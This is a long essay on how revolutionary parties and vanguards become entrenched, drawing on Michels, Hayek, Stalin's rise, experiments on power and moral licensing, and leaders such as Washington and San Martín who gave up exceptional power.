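In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, the sociologist Robert Michels studied the rise of oligarchy in the labour movement. He had belonged to the German Social Democratic Party for several years. The party was devoted to democracy and equality, so if even it came under the control of a few leaders, other organisations were unlikely to avoid the same outcome.

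Michels agreed that workers have to organise, since a lone worker is defenceless against an employer. But ten thousand members can't meet in one hall or settle every dispute themselves, so they choose delegates. At first they control the delegates tightly. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win, and he could not open wage talks without written authority signed by every member. Many English unions chose delegates in rotation or by lot.

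As the organisation grows, its work becomes more complicated. Someone has to understand labour law, taxation and parliamentary procedure, so the party trains specialists. The German party opened a school for its officials in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. Before long only the officials know how to do the work, so the members can't dismiss them without harming the party.

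Leaders can exploit this by threatening to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 Italian socialist deputies resigned after a quarrel with party members over a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three, and the deputies' position was stronger than before.

Leaders also control posts and information. In some German districts, they took turns nominating one another as congress delegates. They pressed critics to publish only in newspapers that the party executive controlled. When young socialists formed their own movement, the leaders set up a central committee for it and gave the young socialists four of the twelve seats. The leaders justified such measures by claiming a better grasp of socialist theory, much as Lenin justified the leadership of his party.

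Most members put up with this, and many are glad to let somebody else do the work. Michels estimated that between a thirtieth and a tenth of a party's voters were enrolled members, and far fewer came to meetings. He concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy." His *iron law of oligarchy* holds that every large organisation comes to be run by a few people who cannot easily be removed. The encyclopaedia article *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* adds that, for the German party's leaders, the organisation had become an end in itself.

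Michels's account doesn't depend on bad leaders, so even a vanguard with good ones has reason to worry. But he overstated his case when he called the tendency toward oligarchy a law. He drew most of his evidence from a few socialist parties, and he blamed part of what he saw on a supposed German instinct for obedience. (He later joined Mussolini's Fascist Party.) Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), a critical article in an American socialist magazine, still accepts that large parties tend to fall under the control of their professional staff.

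Michels also conceded that members who cannot govern may still be able to replace one set of leaders with another. This matters because the few people who run a party are not entrenched if a rival small group can remove them.

### The union that kept two parties

For decades, the American printers' union, the International Typographical Union, had two active parties that competed in real elections and regularly turned each other out of office. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the union in *Union Democracy* (1956), which AcaWiki's summary describes as an extended rebuttal of Michels.

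Lipset, Trow and Coleman traced this to the printers' working lives. Union officers earned little more than skilled printers, so an officer who lost an election could return to the print shop without much hardship. Many printers worked at night and spent their free time with other printers, in clubs and sports teams that the union's leaders did not run. Opponents could meet there, gain a following and learn to lead. The large local branches had developed before the national union became strong and remained independent enough to shelter an opposition. Rules on hiring and seniority made it hard to punish a critic by taking away his job.

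Lipset (1988), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short look back at the book, stressed that people with similar traits behave differently in different settings. The printers did not need unusually virtuous officers, because officers lost little if they were voted out and everyone else could oppose them safely.

*Union Democracy* is nearly as pessimistic as Michels, because few organisations share the conditions that kept the printers' union democratic. A Bolshevik official who lost his post in the 1920s usually had no trade to return to, and the party's 1921 ban on factions prohibited anything like the union's two-party system.

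### Hayek on the path to promotion

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1944) argued in *Why the Worst Get on Top* that dictatorship as a system would bring the wrong people to the top. Some people during the Second World War thought instead that dictatorships were cruel only because thugs had founded them, and that decent people could run the same system well.

Hayek thought that a dictator needs a large, united following and that educated people disagree too much to form one. The dictator therefore has to appeal to people with cruder tastes, and then wins over the gullible by repetition. Hayek also thought people agree more easily on whom to hate than on what to build, so the dictator unites his followers by giving them an enemy.

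The claim about education is weak. The Bolshevik leaders of 1917 were well read, and about half of the officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. The point about enemies is much better supported, since the French and Russian governments both searched long for hidden conspirators.

Hayek's argument about the staff is stronger. A government that puts one goal above everything else will sometimes need people to spy, deceive, intimidate and kill. People with strong moral convictions will hesitate or refuse, while others will do the work and earn their superiors' trust. Hayek wrote that "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power." This can happen even if the leaders don't prefer cruel subordinates, as long as the work is cruel and promotion depends on doing it well.

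Hayek linked the argument about promotion to a larger claim that a democratic government which tries to plan the economy must either become dictatorial or abandon its plans. Britain's Labour government nationalised major industries after 1945 and left office when it lost the 1951 election. But the argument about promotion applies wherever a government needs a secret police, whether or not it plans the economy.

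He was less convincing when he denied that the people who direct such a system could act from idealism. In 1791, Robespierre called for the abolition of the death penalty. His later conduct is easier to explain by conviction, or by the effects of fear and power, than by a lifelong lack of scruples.

### A model of repeated contests

Even a modest advantage for the ruthless can add up. Suppose a vanguard has 100 members, 10 of them ruthless, and goes through a series of purges or leadership struggles. In each one, 80 percent of the ruthless survive and 50 percent of the others do.

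| Contests so far | Ruthless members left | Others left | Ruthless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 8 | 45 | 15% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 22.5 | 22% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 11.3 | 31% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 42% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 54% |

Ruthless members survive each contest 80 percent of the time and others 50 percent, so each contest multiplies the ratio of ruthless members to others by 1.6. After five contests about six people remain, and slightly more than half of them are ruthless, although nobody's character has changed. If ruthless members survived each contest only 60 percent of the time, their final share would be about 22 percent.

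The model assumes that ruthlessness is a fixed trait, that it helps equally in every contest, and that nobody joins or returns. Newcomers make a large difference. If the vanguard refills its ranks to 100 after each contest, and one recruit in ten is ruthless, the ruthless share never rises above 22 percent. Recruitment stops being a safeguard if top posts go only to veterans, or if veterans recruit people like themselves.

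The model also fails when ruthlessness frightens people into uniting against the ruthless. If the survival rates were reversed in the last two contests, the ruthless share would fall back to 15 percent. Robespierre's enemies united against him out of fear in July 1794, although several of them were ruthless too.

### How Stalin won control of the party

Joseph Stalin became General Secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922. His office, the Secretariat, kept the party's records and assigned its members to posts. It made roughly 10,000 assignments in his first year.

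The people it placed included the secretaries who ran the party in the provinces. These secretaries strongly influenced who went to the party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, which chose the General Secretary and the Politburo, the small group that decided policy. Luxemburg had warned in 1904 that leaders who control local committees can choose the people who are supposed to control them.

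The congress of December 1925 shows how well this worked. Grigory Zinoviev, who ran the party in Leningrad (formerly Petrograd), and Lev Kamenev turned against Stalin at the congress and lost by 559 votes to 65. Almost all their support came from the Leningrad delegation, because Zinoviev's machine worked the same way as Stalin's but covered only one city. Within weeks Stalin's allies had replaced Leningrad's party leadership, and the city's party members were voting the other way.

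The historian James Harris has questioned how closely Stalin directed all this. He found that the Secretariat was swamped with requests and often couldn't choose carefully whom to send where. In his view, many provincial secretaries backed Stalin because Stalin protected them from local rivals and from demands for open elections. If so, Stalin depended less on hand-picked followers than on a class of officials who feared losing their posts, which is closer to what Michels described.

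### Lenin's warning

Lenin saw part of the danger. In December 1922, seriously ill, he dictated a letter to the next party congress, warning that Stalin had gathered enormous power as General Secretary and might not use it with enough care. In January he added that Stalin was too rude for the post, and asked the party to find a way to replace him with someone more patient and considerate. (The historian Stephen Kotkin doubts that Lenin really dictated the letter, but the party's leaders treated it as genuine.)

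A stroke in March 1923 ended Lenin's political career before he could act on the warning, and he died the following January. His widow, Nadezhda Krupskaya, gave the letter to the Central Committee in May 1924. Zinoviev and Kamenev were then Stalin's allies and feared Trotsky more, so they argued for keeping Stalin in his post. The letter also criticised them and Trotsky, so every leading contender had a reason to keep it quiet. Delegates to the congress heard it in closed meetings, and the party did not publish it in the Soviet Union until 1956.

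Stalin repeatedly offered to resign in the 1920s, and each time his colleagues refused. Michels had described this manoeuvre in 1911.

Lenin's proposed remedy was also too narrow. He wanted a more considerate General Secretary and a larger Central Committee, but he didn't propose reducing the post's powers or lifting the ban on factions. Anyone who organised a campaign to remove Stalin could therefore be expelled.

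Trotsky, the best-known leader after Lenin, hardly fought back at first against the group that had shut him out. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, attribute this to fear of the Western powers, which made a split in the party look suicidal. Trotsky pledged loyalty to the group when open opposition might have succeeded, and he told the 1924 party congress that nobody could be right against the party.

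### The fate of the leaders of 1917

Stalin defeated his rivals one group at a time. He sided with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Nikolai Bukharin against all three. In 1927 the leadership used the once-secret clause of 1921 to expel Trotsky and Zinoviev from the Central Committee. By the end of 1929 Stalin had defeated Bukharin as well.

The party elected 21 full members to its Central Committee in August 1917. By the end of 1934, seven had died of illness, in an accident or at the hands of the party's enemies. Besides Stalin, 13 were still alive. Eleven of them died at the hands of his police or agents, including Trotsky, whom an agent murdered in Mexico in 1940. The other two, Alexandra Kollontai and Matvei Muranov, died naturally. The police also shot Alexander Shlyapnikov, whom the leadership had tried to expel in 1921, falling one vote short.

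Ruthlessness alone doesn't explain why Stalin won, because most of the main contenders would have counted as ruthless by 1922. Trotsky had defended terror in print, and Zinoviev had governed Petrograd during the Red Terror. Stalin stood out because he controlled appointments, so his victory supports Michels more clearly than Hayek.

The later purges killed Stalin's supporters as well as his opponents. Nikita Khrushchev told the party in 1956 that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934, nearly all of whom had supported Stalin. By the time of these purges, Stalin could kill anyone he distrusted, and loyalty offered little protection.

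The behavior of Stalin's successors after his death in 1953 is harder to explain by selection alone. They had survived the harshest contest in the party's history, and several had signed lists of people to be shot. Yet they released huge numbers of prisoners and ended the mass executions. They did shoot Lavrenty Beria, the former head of the secret police, because they feared he would do the same to them. But Khrushchev gave his main rivals minor jobs after defeating them in 1957, and he received a pension when his colleagues removed him in 1964.

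Their characters had probably not improved, but each of them might lose the next contest, so they all gained from making defeat less dangerous, as the printers had. The regime became much less cruel, but they kept the one-party state, so it was no easier for the public to remove.

### Experiments on power

Historians can't easily tell whether power changes people, because those who reach high office already differ from those who don't. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving people power at random.

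In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues reported experiments with business students in Switzerland, who were paid real money. In the first, 162 "leaders" each decided how to divide money with either one or three followers. They could keep the default split, choose a fairer one, or take 50 extra points for themselves and reduce their followers' total by 60. Some had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180.

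Leaders with one follower and three options made a selfish choice 39 percent of the time. Giving them either two more followers or a fourth option raised this to about 60 percent, and giving them both raised it to 78 percent.

In the second experiment, all the students first said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 percent endorsed the selfish choice. The researchers then gave 168 of them control over a follower for several rounds of decisions. A randomly chosen group of 72 later received two more followers and then the more selfish option. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish choice beforehand, 47 percent of those with little power never acted selfishly in the later rounds, compared with 19 percent of those with more power. People who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of added power.

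These are large effects, but they may not show a change of character. The fourth option offered three times the gain, so it gave leaders a bigger temptation as well as more power. The ordinary selfish choice took 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three, which may have made it feel less harmful to leaders with three followers. Also, more than half of the leaders with little power broke their own rule at least once.

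*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found that the effect of power on selfishness depends on a person's moral identity, meaning how central being moral is to their sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity more selfish and people with a strong one less selfish. This seemed to happen because power made the first group less aware of the moral side of a decision and the second group more aware of it.

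That result is more hopeful than the Swiss one, but the studies measured different things. It concerns moral identity and feeling powerful, whereas the Swiss study looked at honesty and control over other people's pay.

Some well-known findings in this field have not held up. An influential 2006 experiment suggested that powerful people are worse at seeing another person's point of view. Participants who had recalled having power were more likely to draw an E on their foreheads so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to others. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records that the large Many Labs 3 project found no such effect in 2016.

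*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people. Making people feel powerful for a short time had no significant overall effect on how helpful or generous they were. The effect varied with how visible the behaviour was to others and the kind of appeal people were responding to.

An average of zero could result from opposite effects in different people, and other recent work suggests this. The W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) describes a review of more than 400 studies, which found that power strengthens the traits leaders already have and works more through their feelings than their thinking. Experiments described by SPSP, a society of psychologists, suggest that power makes people act on the view of cheating they already have. The University of Melbourne's *Power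 corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that power increases people's sense of entitlement, with the worst effects in those who want power most.

If power mainly amplifies the traits people already have, a vanguard whose contests favour ruthless and ambitious people would be giving power to those it affects worst. But a student who controls a few dollars for an hour is in a very different position from a ruler who controls an army for twenty years, and no experiment can test the effects of flattery, fear and isolation over that time.

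### Why regimes born of revolution last

Revolutionary regimes have lasted much longer than other dictatorships, even though harsh leadership might be expected to weaken a regime by driving its own members to rebel. Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) compared all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*. According to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*, the revolutionary regimes averaged nearly 40 years in power and the others averaged 15.

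In their book, Levitsky and Way count 20 of the 355 autocracies since 1900 as revolutionary, meaning that a mass movement from outside the state overthrew the old regime by force, the state collapsed, and the new rulers tried to transform society. Of these, 71 percent survived for at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of the rest. Those figures work out to average breakdown rates of about 1 percent a year for revolutionary regimes and 5 percent for the others. The gap remained after they allowed for wealth, economic growth, oil and regime type.

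In their account, the revolutionaries' radicalism provokes a violent reaction, often with foreign support. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. If the regime survives, the war unites its leadership, because leaving the party now looks like treason. The war also produces a new army and police, which the party's own people build and command. By then the regime has destroyed the rival parties, churches or landowners that could have organised an opposition. Each result guards against one of the usual ways dictatorships fall, namely splits at the top, military coups and mass protest.

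Purges are consistent with this pattern. Levitsky and Way argue that Stalin, Mao Zedong and Pol Pot could kill so many of their colleagues because those colleagues were too united to break away. Regimes can also last without purges on that scale, as Cuba's and Vietnam's have.

Twenty cases is a small sample, and a movement that can win a civil war may have been unusually strong to begin with, in which case the war did not make it strong. Levitsky and Way reply that many of these movements were weak at first. The Bolsheviks were divided and had almost no forces outside the main cities in October 1917, and Cuba's Communist Party did not hold its first congress until 1975. This only partly answers the objection, because a loosely organised party can still have committed followers.

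It is also unclear how much the radical programme matters. Levitsky and Way exclude regimes such as Uganda's, where rebels won a war and built a new army without trying to remake society, but say these are often robust too. Perhaps both kinds of regime last mainly because they won a war using an army of their own.

Radicalism is very risky for the revolutionaries themselves. Romanian troops destroyed Hungary's soviet republic in 1919 after about four months, and foreign forces overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and the first Taliban government in Afghanistan. Other revolutionaries softened their programmes to avoid a war. Levitsky and Way find that such regimes tend to be less stable, because they never form a united leadership or destroy their rivals. Bolivia's regime lasted 12 years and Guinea-Bissau's 25, although Algeria's was still in power after 60. A vanguard that compromises early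 may be easier to remove later, which is good for the public but gives its leaders a reason not to compromise.

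## Utopian certainty and moral licensing

Leaders may also refuse to compromise because they think their goal is worth almost any sacrifice. In the years after the Second World War, the historian Jacob Talmon and the philosophers Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin each argued that belief in a perfect society tends to produce tyranny. If they were right, a sincere idealist may be a worse person to trust with exceptional power than a careerist, because the careerist might eventually be satisfied with what he has.

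### One true answer

Talmon's *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy* (1952) distinguishes two kinds of democrat, both of whom value liberty. Liberal democrats treat politics as trial and error and leave much of life outside it. Totalitarian democrats assume "a sole and exclusive truth in politics" and a perfect social order that people are bound to reach. Because many people resist that order, its believers think of people as they were meant to be rather than as they are. On this view, they can coerce anyone who disagrees "without any real violation of the democratic principle", because they are giving him what he would want if he understood himself.

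Talmon blamed this idea largely on Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau used the term "general will" for what citizens want for the common good, as opposed to their private interests. He wrote that a citizen who loses a vote was simply mistaken about the general will. Talmon took the general will to be a truth that people can discover or miss, like a truth of mathematics, so on his reading opposition is an error.

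A government that thinks this way has little reason to obey an election it has lost. It can take the loss to mean only that the voters aren't ready, much as Lenin's theory let his party blame workers' disagreement on bourgeois influence. The coercion is still supposed to be temporary, ending once everybody agrees. But Talmon asks whether it would end because people had learned to live in harmony "or because all opponents have been eliminated".

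Dubnov (2008), in *Priest or Jester*, writes that almost all the classic postwar studies of totalitarianism had to take account of Talmon's thesis, though many scholars disagreed with it. Talmon's reading of Rousseau is the easiest part to attack. Rousseau held that citizens had to vote on the laws themselves. The Bolsheviks told the majority that it was mistaken, whereas Rousseau said this of an outvoted minority. He also wanted any dictatorship to have a very short term that nobody could extend. An essay in The New York Review of Books suggests that readers in each age find their own politics foreshadowed in Rousseau, and that those in Talmon's age found totalitarianism.

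Irving Kristol raised a different objection in *Two Varieties of Democracy* (1952), a review in *Commentary*. He thought Talmon was "deceived by the very myth he has set out to expose". Talmon had called the Jacobin government a dictatorship of the popular masses, even though he had described the rigging of the 1793 elections. If Kristol was right, the Jacobins may have used the general will to defend power they held for other reasons. Greer's figures tie most of the executions to regions in revolt, which also suggests that doctrine only partly explains the killing.

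Talmon conceded that certainty doesn't always lead to force. The radical Christian sects of earlier centuries were sure they knew God's will, but with a few exceptions, such as Calvin's Geneva and Anabaptist Münster, they avoided imposing it on everyone else. Talmon argued that they didn't have to settle everything on earth because they expected life to continue in eternity. On this account, certainty becomes dangerous when people also believe they must soon build the perfect society themselves.

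### Why a long project needs obedience

In his 1947 lecture *Utopia and Violence*, the philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason why such believers would hold on to power. He argued that utopians who disagree are like followers of rival religions, and each group has to convert the others or crush them, because science can't settle which ideal is right and argument often can't either. They need to settle it because they think an action is rational only if it serves some end, so a government must decide what the ideal society is before working out how to reach it.

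An ideal society takes decades to build, and people may change their minds about the ideal along the way. Changing direction would waste the earlier sacrifices, so the government has a reason to suppress criticism and keep the aim fixed. Because a free election could change the aim, Popper's argument implies that a utopian government must stay in power until the project is finished, even if none of its members enjoys ruling.

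Popper did not object to political ideals as such. He wanted reformers to fight "concrete evils" such as poverty, disease and illiteracy by direct means, because people agree more easily on the worst evils around them than on the best society. He called this approach piecemeal social engineering. It also lets a government find and correct its mistakes while they are still small.

Popper's distinction works less well for a vanguard that says it is averting a catastrophe. A catastrophe is surely a concrete evil, but Popper thought people could agree about evils because they experience them "here and now" or meet others who do, and nobody has yet experienced a predicted catastrophe. If outsiders cannot check the prediction, they must take the vanguard's word for it, as they would with a utopia. Anyone in Petrograd could learn in February 1918 that the German army was advancing, but the French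 public could not check Robespierre's claims about hidden conspirators.

Popper also asked people to argue in the spirit of "I think I am right, but I may be wrong". Cromwell gave similar advice in 1650, when he begged the leaders of the Scottish church to "think it possible you may be mistaken". He defeated their army a month later and took the victory as God's verdict.

### No price too high

Berlin's version of this argument is the best known. The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* explains that he blamed atrocities and other terrible consequences on the notion of a "final solution", a state of affairs that would reconcile all human aims. In a message he wrote in 1994, Berlin added that people who are truly convinced they can reach such a society must think no sacrifice too great for it.

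The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Suppose success would save a billion lives, and the rulers believe that staying in power raises the chance of success by one in a thousand. Staying is then worth a million lives on average. If it costs a hundred thousand deaths, the expected benefit is still ten times the cost. In general, the rulers will stay if

gain in the chance of success × lives at stake > lives lost by staying

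The more lives they believe are at stake, the smaller the gain they need.

| Lives at stake | Gain in the chance of success that outweighs 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 10 percentage points |
| 100 million | More than 0.1 points |
| 1 billion | More than 0.01 points |
| 1 trillion, counting future generations | More than 0.00001 points |

This is the same rule as for ending an emergency, p × L > C, with L so large that the inequality holds for almost any C. A kind ruler who cares about every one of the hundred thousand could follow it without hatred or ambition, and would probably feel terrible about it.

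Berlin rejected the idea that a perfect society is possible. In a passage from his 1994 message, reproduced in Tarnmoor's *Beware of the Passionate Idealist* (2014), he argued that good things such as liberty and equality conflict, so nobody can have all of them, "not only in practice, but even in theory". This is a good answer to someone who promises paradise, but not to someone who only wants to prevent a famine or a war, since people can survive without agreeing on what to value.

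Popper held that nobody may treat one generation's misery as a mere means to the happiness of later ones, and that promising more happiness, or happiness for more generations, doesn't improve the argument. Many people will share that view, but the example above trades lives for lives, as governments at war do all the time, and a complete ban on such trades would be hard to defend.

A more damaging reply is that the billion lives can also be a reason against causing the hundred thousand deaths. If those deaths provoke a revolt or bring worse leaders to the top, they may lower the chance of success. Lowering it by one in a thousand would mean a million more deaths on average, in addition to the hundred thousand. Large stakes make the chance of success very important, but they aren't evidence that staying in power raises it.

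The rulers are also very unlikely to know the chance that precisely. Suppose they estimate that staying in power adds 0.1 percentage points, when such estimates are typically off by about 5 points. Suppose also that the true effect is typically about 1 point and is equally likely to be harmful or helpful. The standard statistical correction for a noisy estimate then shrinks the gain to about 0.004 points, which is worth roughly 38,000 lives, fewer than the hundred thousand deaths.

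Even after this correction, the rulers can still reach their conclusion by claiming that ten billion lives are at stake. Rivals with the opposite programme can make the same claim, which would give each side a justification for killing the other. An honest group that accepts the calculation therefore has a strong reason to let outsiders check its estimates, especially since it has a stake in the result.

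### Believers who left and cynics who stayed

Belief in a supreme good is not enough to cause entrenchment, since many believers never sought power. In 1825 Robert Owen, a Welsh-born mill owner, bought a town in Indiana to start a community of equals that he expected the whole world to copy. The members quarrelled, and the experiment ended in about two years. Owen was as confident as any Jacobin, but he had no army and members could leave.

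Other idealists accepted slow reform. British abolitionists considered slavery a sin but spent decades petitioning Parliament. The law they won in 1833 paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and made most of the people it freed keep working for their former owners for several more years. The campaigners' patience kept the change lawful, but enslaved people suffered through the delay.

The Communist Party of India (Marxist) is a harder case for Talmon, Popper and Berlin. Its constitution calls it "the revolutionary vanguard of the working class of India" and sets the dictatorship of the proletariat as its aim. It led the government of West Bengal, a state with more people than most European countries, from 1977 until 2011, when it lost an election and left office. Its members had often used violence against local opponents, but a state government in India doesn't control the army, and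 the national government would not have let the party ignore an election.

Rulers without a utopian vision have also held on to power. Gnassingbé Eyadéma took control of Togo in 1967 and governed until he died in 2005, with little ideology beyond national unity and a cult of himself. Sani Abacha in Nigeria and Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic are other examples.

Utopian belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for entrenchment, but it may make entrenchment more likely or longer once a group controls the army and the courts. A leader who wants only wealth and safety might give up power in exchange for a pension and an amnesty, but these wouldn't satisfy a leader who wants to build a utopia. The longevity of revolutionary regimes fits this idea, although Levitsky and Way attribute much of it to the wars those regimes fought.

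### Moral conviction and fair procedure

In psychology, a *moral conviction* is an attitude based on a person's fundamental sense of right and wrong. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reports that people experience these attitudes as true for everyone, and that authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on them.

This independence can weaken respect for procedure. In 2006 the US Supreme Court sided with Oregon, whose law allowed doctors to help dying patients end their lives. Linda Skitka studied how people reacted and described the results in the Hidden Brain podcast episode *Moral Combat*. Many people accepted the ruling even if they disagreed with it, but those with strong moral convictions did not. They thought the court fairer and more trustworthy if they liked the decision, and less fair, trustworthy and legitimate if they didn't.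 A ruler who judged elections this way would respect only those his side won.

Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025) add in *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* that people who see an issue in strongly moral terms tend to be very confident whether or not they are right, and are unwilling to look for information that might correct them. That would make it harder for a vanguard to notice that the danger had passed.

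But moral conviction also helps people resist a vanguard. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, a 2025 study, cites an experiment as evidence that moral convictions withstand social pressure. Students in the experiment who opposed torture on moral grounds were less likely than others to go along with a group that favoured it. David Riazanov must have needed similar independence to vote against dissolving the Constituent Assembly when most of his party supported it.

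Most people with strong convictions act on them peacefully, if they act at all. *Social movements and collective behavior* cites an analysis of 36 studies, with nearly 25,000 participants, that found a correlation of 0.36 between moral conviction or obligation and taking part in protests, which are a normal part of democratic politics. Conviction or obligation would then account for about 13 percent of the variation in who protests.

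### Moral licensing

People might also behave worse after an act that confirms their good character, a reported tendency called *moral licensing*. The psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the pioneering experiments in 2001. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the experiments worked.

In the first experiment, some students judged blatantly sexist statements, such as the claim that most women are better off at home with the children, while others judged milder versions about only "some women". Since the first group had more to disagree with, its members could feel surer that they weren't sexist. All the students then read about a tough sales job in the building trade and said whether a man or a woman would suit it better. Men who had rejected the blatant statements favoured a man much more strongly than men in the other group. The two groups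 of women hardly differed.

In the second experiment, students first chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. One applicant was clearly the best, and the researchers varied whether that person was a white woman, a black man or a white man. Students who had seen an outstanding woman or black man later expressed stronger preferences for men or for white people in a different hiring decision.

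In 2015, Irene Blanken and two co-authors combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found an average effect of *d* = 0.31, where *d* measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person who had just done something good would behave worse than a random person from the comparison group about 59 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent expected with no effect.

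That estimate was probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott applied two standard corrections for this bias. One reduced the effect to 0.18. The other reduced it to −0.05, which would mean good deeds very slightly improve later behaviour.

Attempts to repeat the original experiments also had disappointing results. Many Labs 3 repeated Monin and Miller's first experiment and found an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.87 for men in the original. Xiao and colleagues repeated the second with 932 Americans online and found almost no effect on preferences between black and white candidates. In the decision about men and women, people who had first seen an outstanding woman were less inclined to favour a man, the opposite of licensing.

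Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. They suspected that moral licensing depends on reputation, so they compared experiments in which someone could see what participants did with experiments in which no one could. The table gives effect sizes in a measure very similar to Cohen's *d*.

| Experiments | Average effect | After correcting for publication bias |
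|---|---|---|
| All | 0.21 | Slightly below zero |
| Nobody watching | 0.13 | About zero |
| Somebody clearly watching | 0.65 | 0.51 |

This could explain why so many recent attempts failed, since researchers now run many studies online, where participants are alone. But the estimate for people who knew they were being watched rests on only 11 results and 546 participants, and the corrected effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.79. There is now very little support for licensing in private, where people would be excusing their behavior only to themselves.

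These results fall far short of explaining a dictatorship. The experiments measure outcomes such as a hiring preference or a small donation, often within minutes of a mildly good deed. Rotella and colleagues themselves say that people won't steal a car after giving to charity.

Licensing also describes committed revolutionaries poorly. In one version of the theory, good deeds earn moral credit, which people use up by doing things they still consider wrong. Lenin thought closing newspapers was right, so he didn't see it as using up credit. In the other version, a good record changes how an ambiguous act looks, so that preferring a male candidate no longer seems sexist. A party famous for fighting tyranny might likewise find it easier to present censorship as a defence of freedom.

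If moral licensing depends on an audience, the public's trust may matter more than the ruler's conscience. People who remember what the revolutionaries suffered in prison or exile may forgive them for postponing an election when they would not forgive a ruler without that history. The laboratory studies did not test this, and rulers without such a history have postponed elections just as easily.

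## Leaders who gave up exceptional power

George Washington had an army, and the public trusted him enough to excuse a long delay in giving up his command, but he resigned in December 1783 and went home. The table compares his case with five others. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana appears twice because he handed over power, took it back and then gave it up again.

| Leader and departure | Power held | Who could have resisted a refusal to leave | Who received the power | What became of the leader |
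|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington, 1783 | Command of the American army | The thirteen states, and soldiers who wanted to go home | The Congress that had appointed him | President from 1789 to 1797 |
| José de San Martín, 1822 | Supreme civil and military power in Peru | His own officers, Peruvian politicians and Simón Bolívar | A new Constituent Congress | A pension and exile in Europe |
| Charles de Gaulle, 1946 | Leadership of France's provisional government | An elected assembly and its three large parties | The same assembly | A return to power in 1958 |
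| Portugal's Armed Forces Movement, 1976 and 1982 | The government, then a veto over laws | Rival officers and the parties that won the 1975 election | An elected parliament and president | One of its officers was president until 1986 |
| Amadou Toumani Touré, 1992 | Leadership of Mali's transitional government | The protesters and civic groups that had defied the last dictator | An elected president | President from 2002 until a coup in 2012 |
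| Jerry Rawlings, 1979 | Leadership of Ghana's junta | Unruly soldiers and parties that had just fought an election | An elected president | A second coup in 1981 |
| Jerry Rawlings, 2001 | The presidency, after eleven years of military rule | Opposition parties, the courts and foreign donors | An elected president from a rival party | Retirement in Ghana, unpunished |

### Washington at Newburgh and Annapolis

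Congress appointed Washington in 1775 to lead the war of independence against Britain. In December 1776, with a British army threatening Philadelphia, it gave him emergency powers to raise troops, seize supplies and arrest people who refused its paper money. The powers were to last six months, the same as a Roman dictator's term.

The army became more dangerous to Congress as peace approached, because Congress was nearly bankrupt and some officers had gone years without pay. Teaching American History's *The Newburgh Address* recounts that in 1782 one of these officers, Lewis Nicola, suggested making Washington king, and that Washington rebuked him. In March 1783 an anonymous letter circulated in the camp at Newburgh, New York. It urged the officers to move into the wilderness and leave the country undefended if the war continued, and to refuse to disband if it ended. A few politicians, including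 Alexander Hamilton, seem to have encouraged the unrest, hoping it would lead to a central government that could raise taxes.

Washington cancelled the meeting the plotters had called and held his own. He told the officers that a moment's thought would show the "physical impossibility" of either plan, and asked them to trust Congress even though it was slow. The officers backed down. Washington then pressed their case and, according to Hattem's *Newburgh Conspiracy*, eventually secured five years' full pay for them.

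That June, to save Congress money, Washington sent two-thirds of his soldiers home. Teaching American History's *Cincinnatus Reborn* describes how he returned his commission to Congress at Annapolis on 23 December, after the last British troops had left New York. To show that the army was under civilian control, he bowed to the members, who took off their hats but did not bow back. Congress then praised him for respecting "the rights of the civil power through all disasters and changes".

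Washington left office again in 1797, after two terms as president. The Constitution did not then limit the number of terms, and he could probably have won a third. Later presidents kept to two terms until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940. But the presidency was an ordinary office with a fixed term, so Washington's departure is better evidence of how he set this custom than of how leaders give up exceptional power.

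### San Martín leaves early

San Martín, an Argentine general, took Lima from the Spanish in July 1821 and became Protector of Peru the next month. He promised to resign the moment the country was free, and told a friend that he did not expect to stay more than a year. He called a congress for May 1822, but his deputy postponed it to July, and it did not meet until 20 September. San Martín resigned that day and left for Chile.

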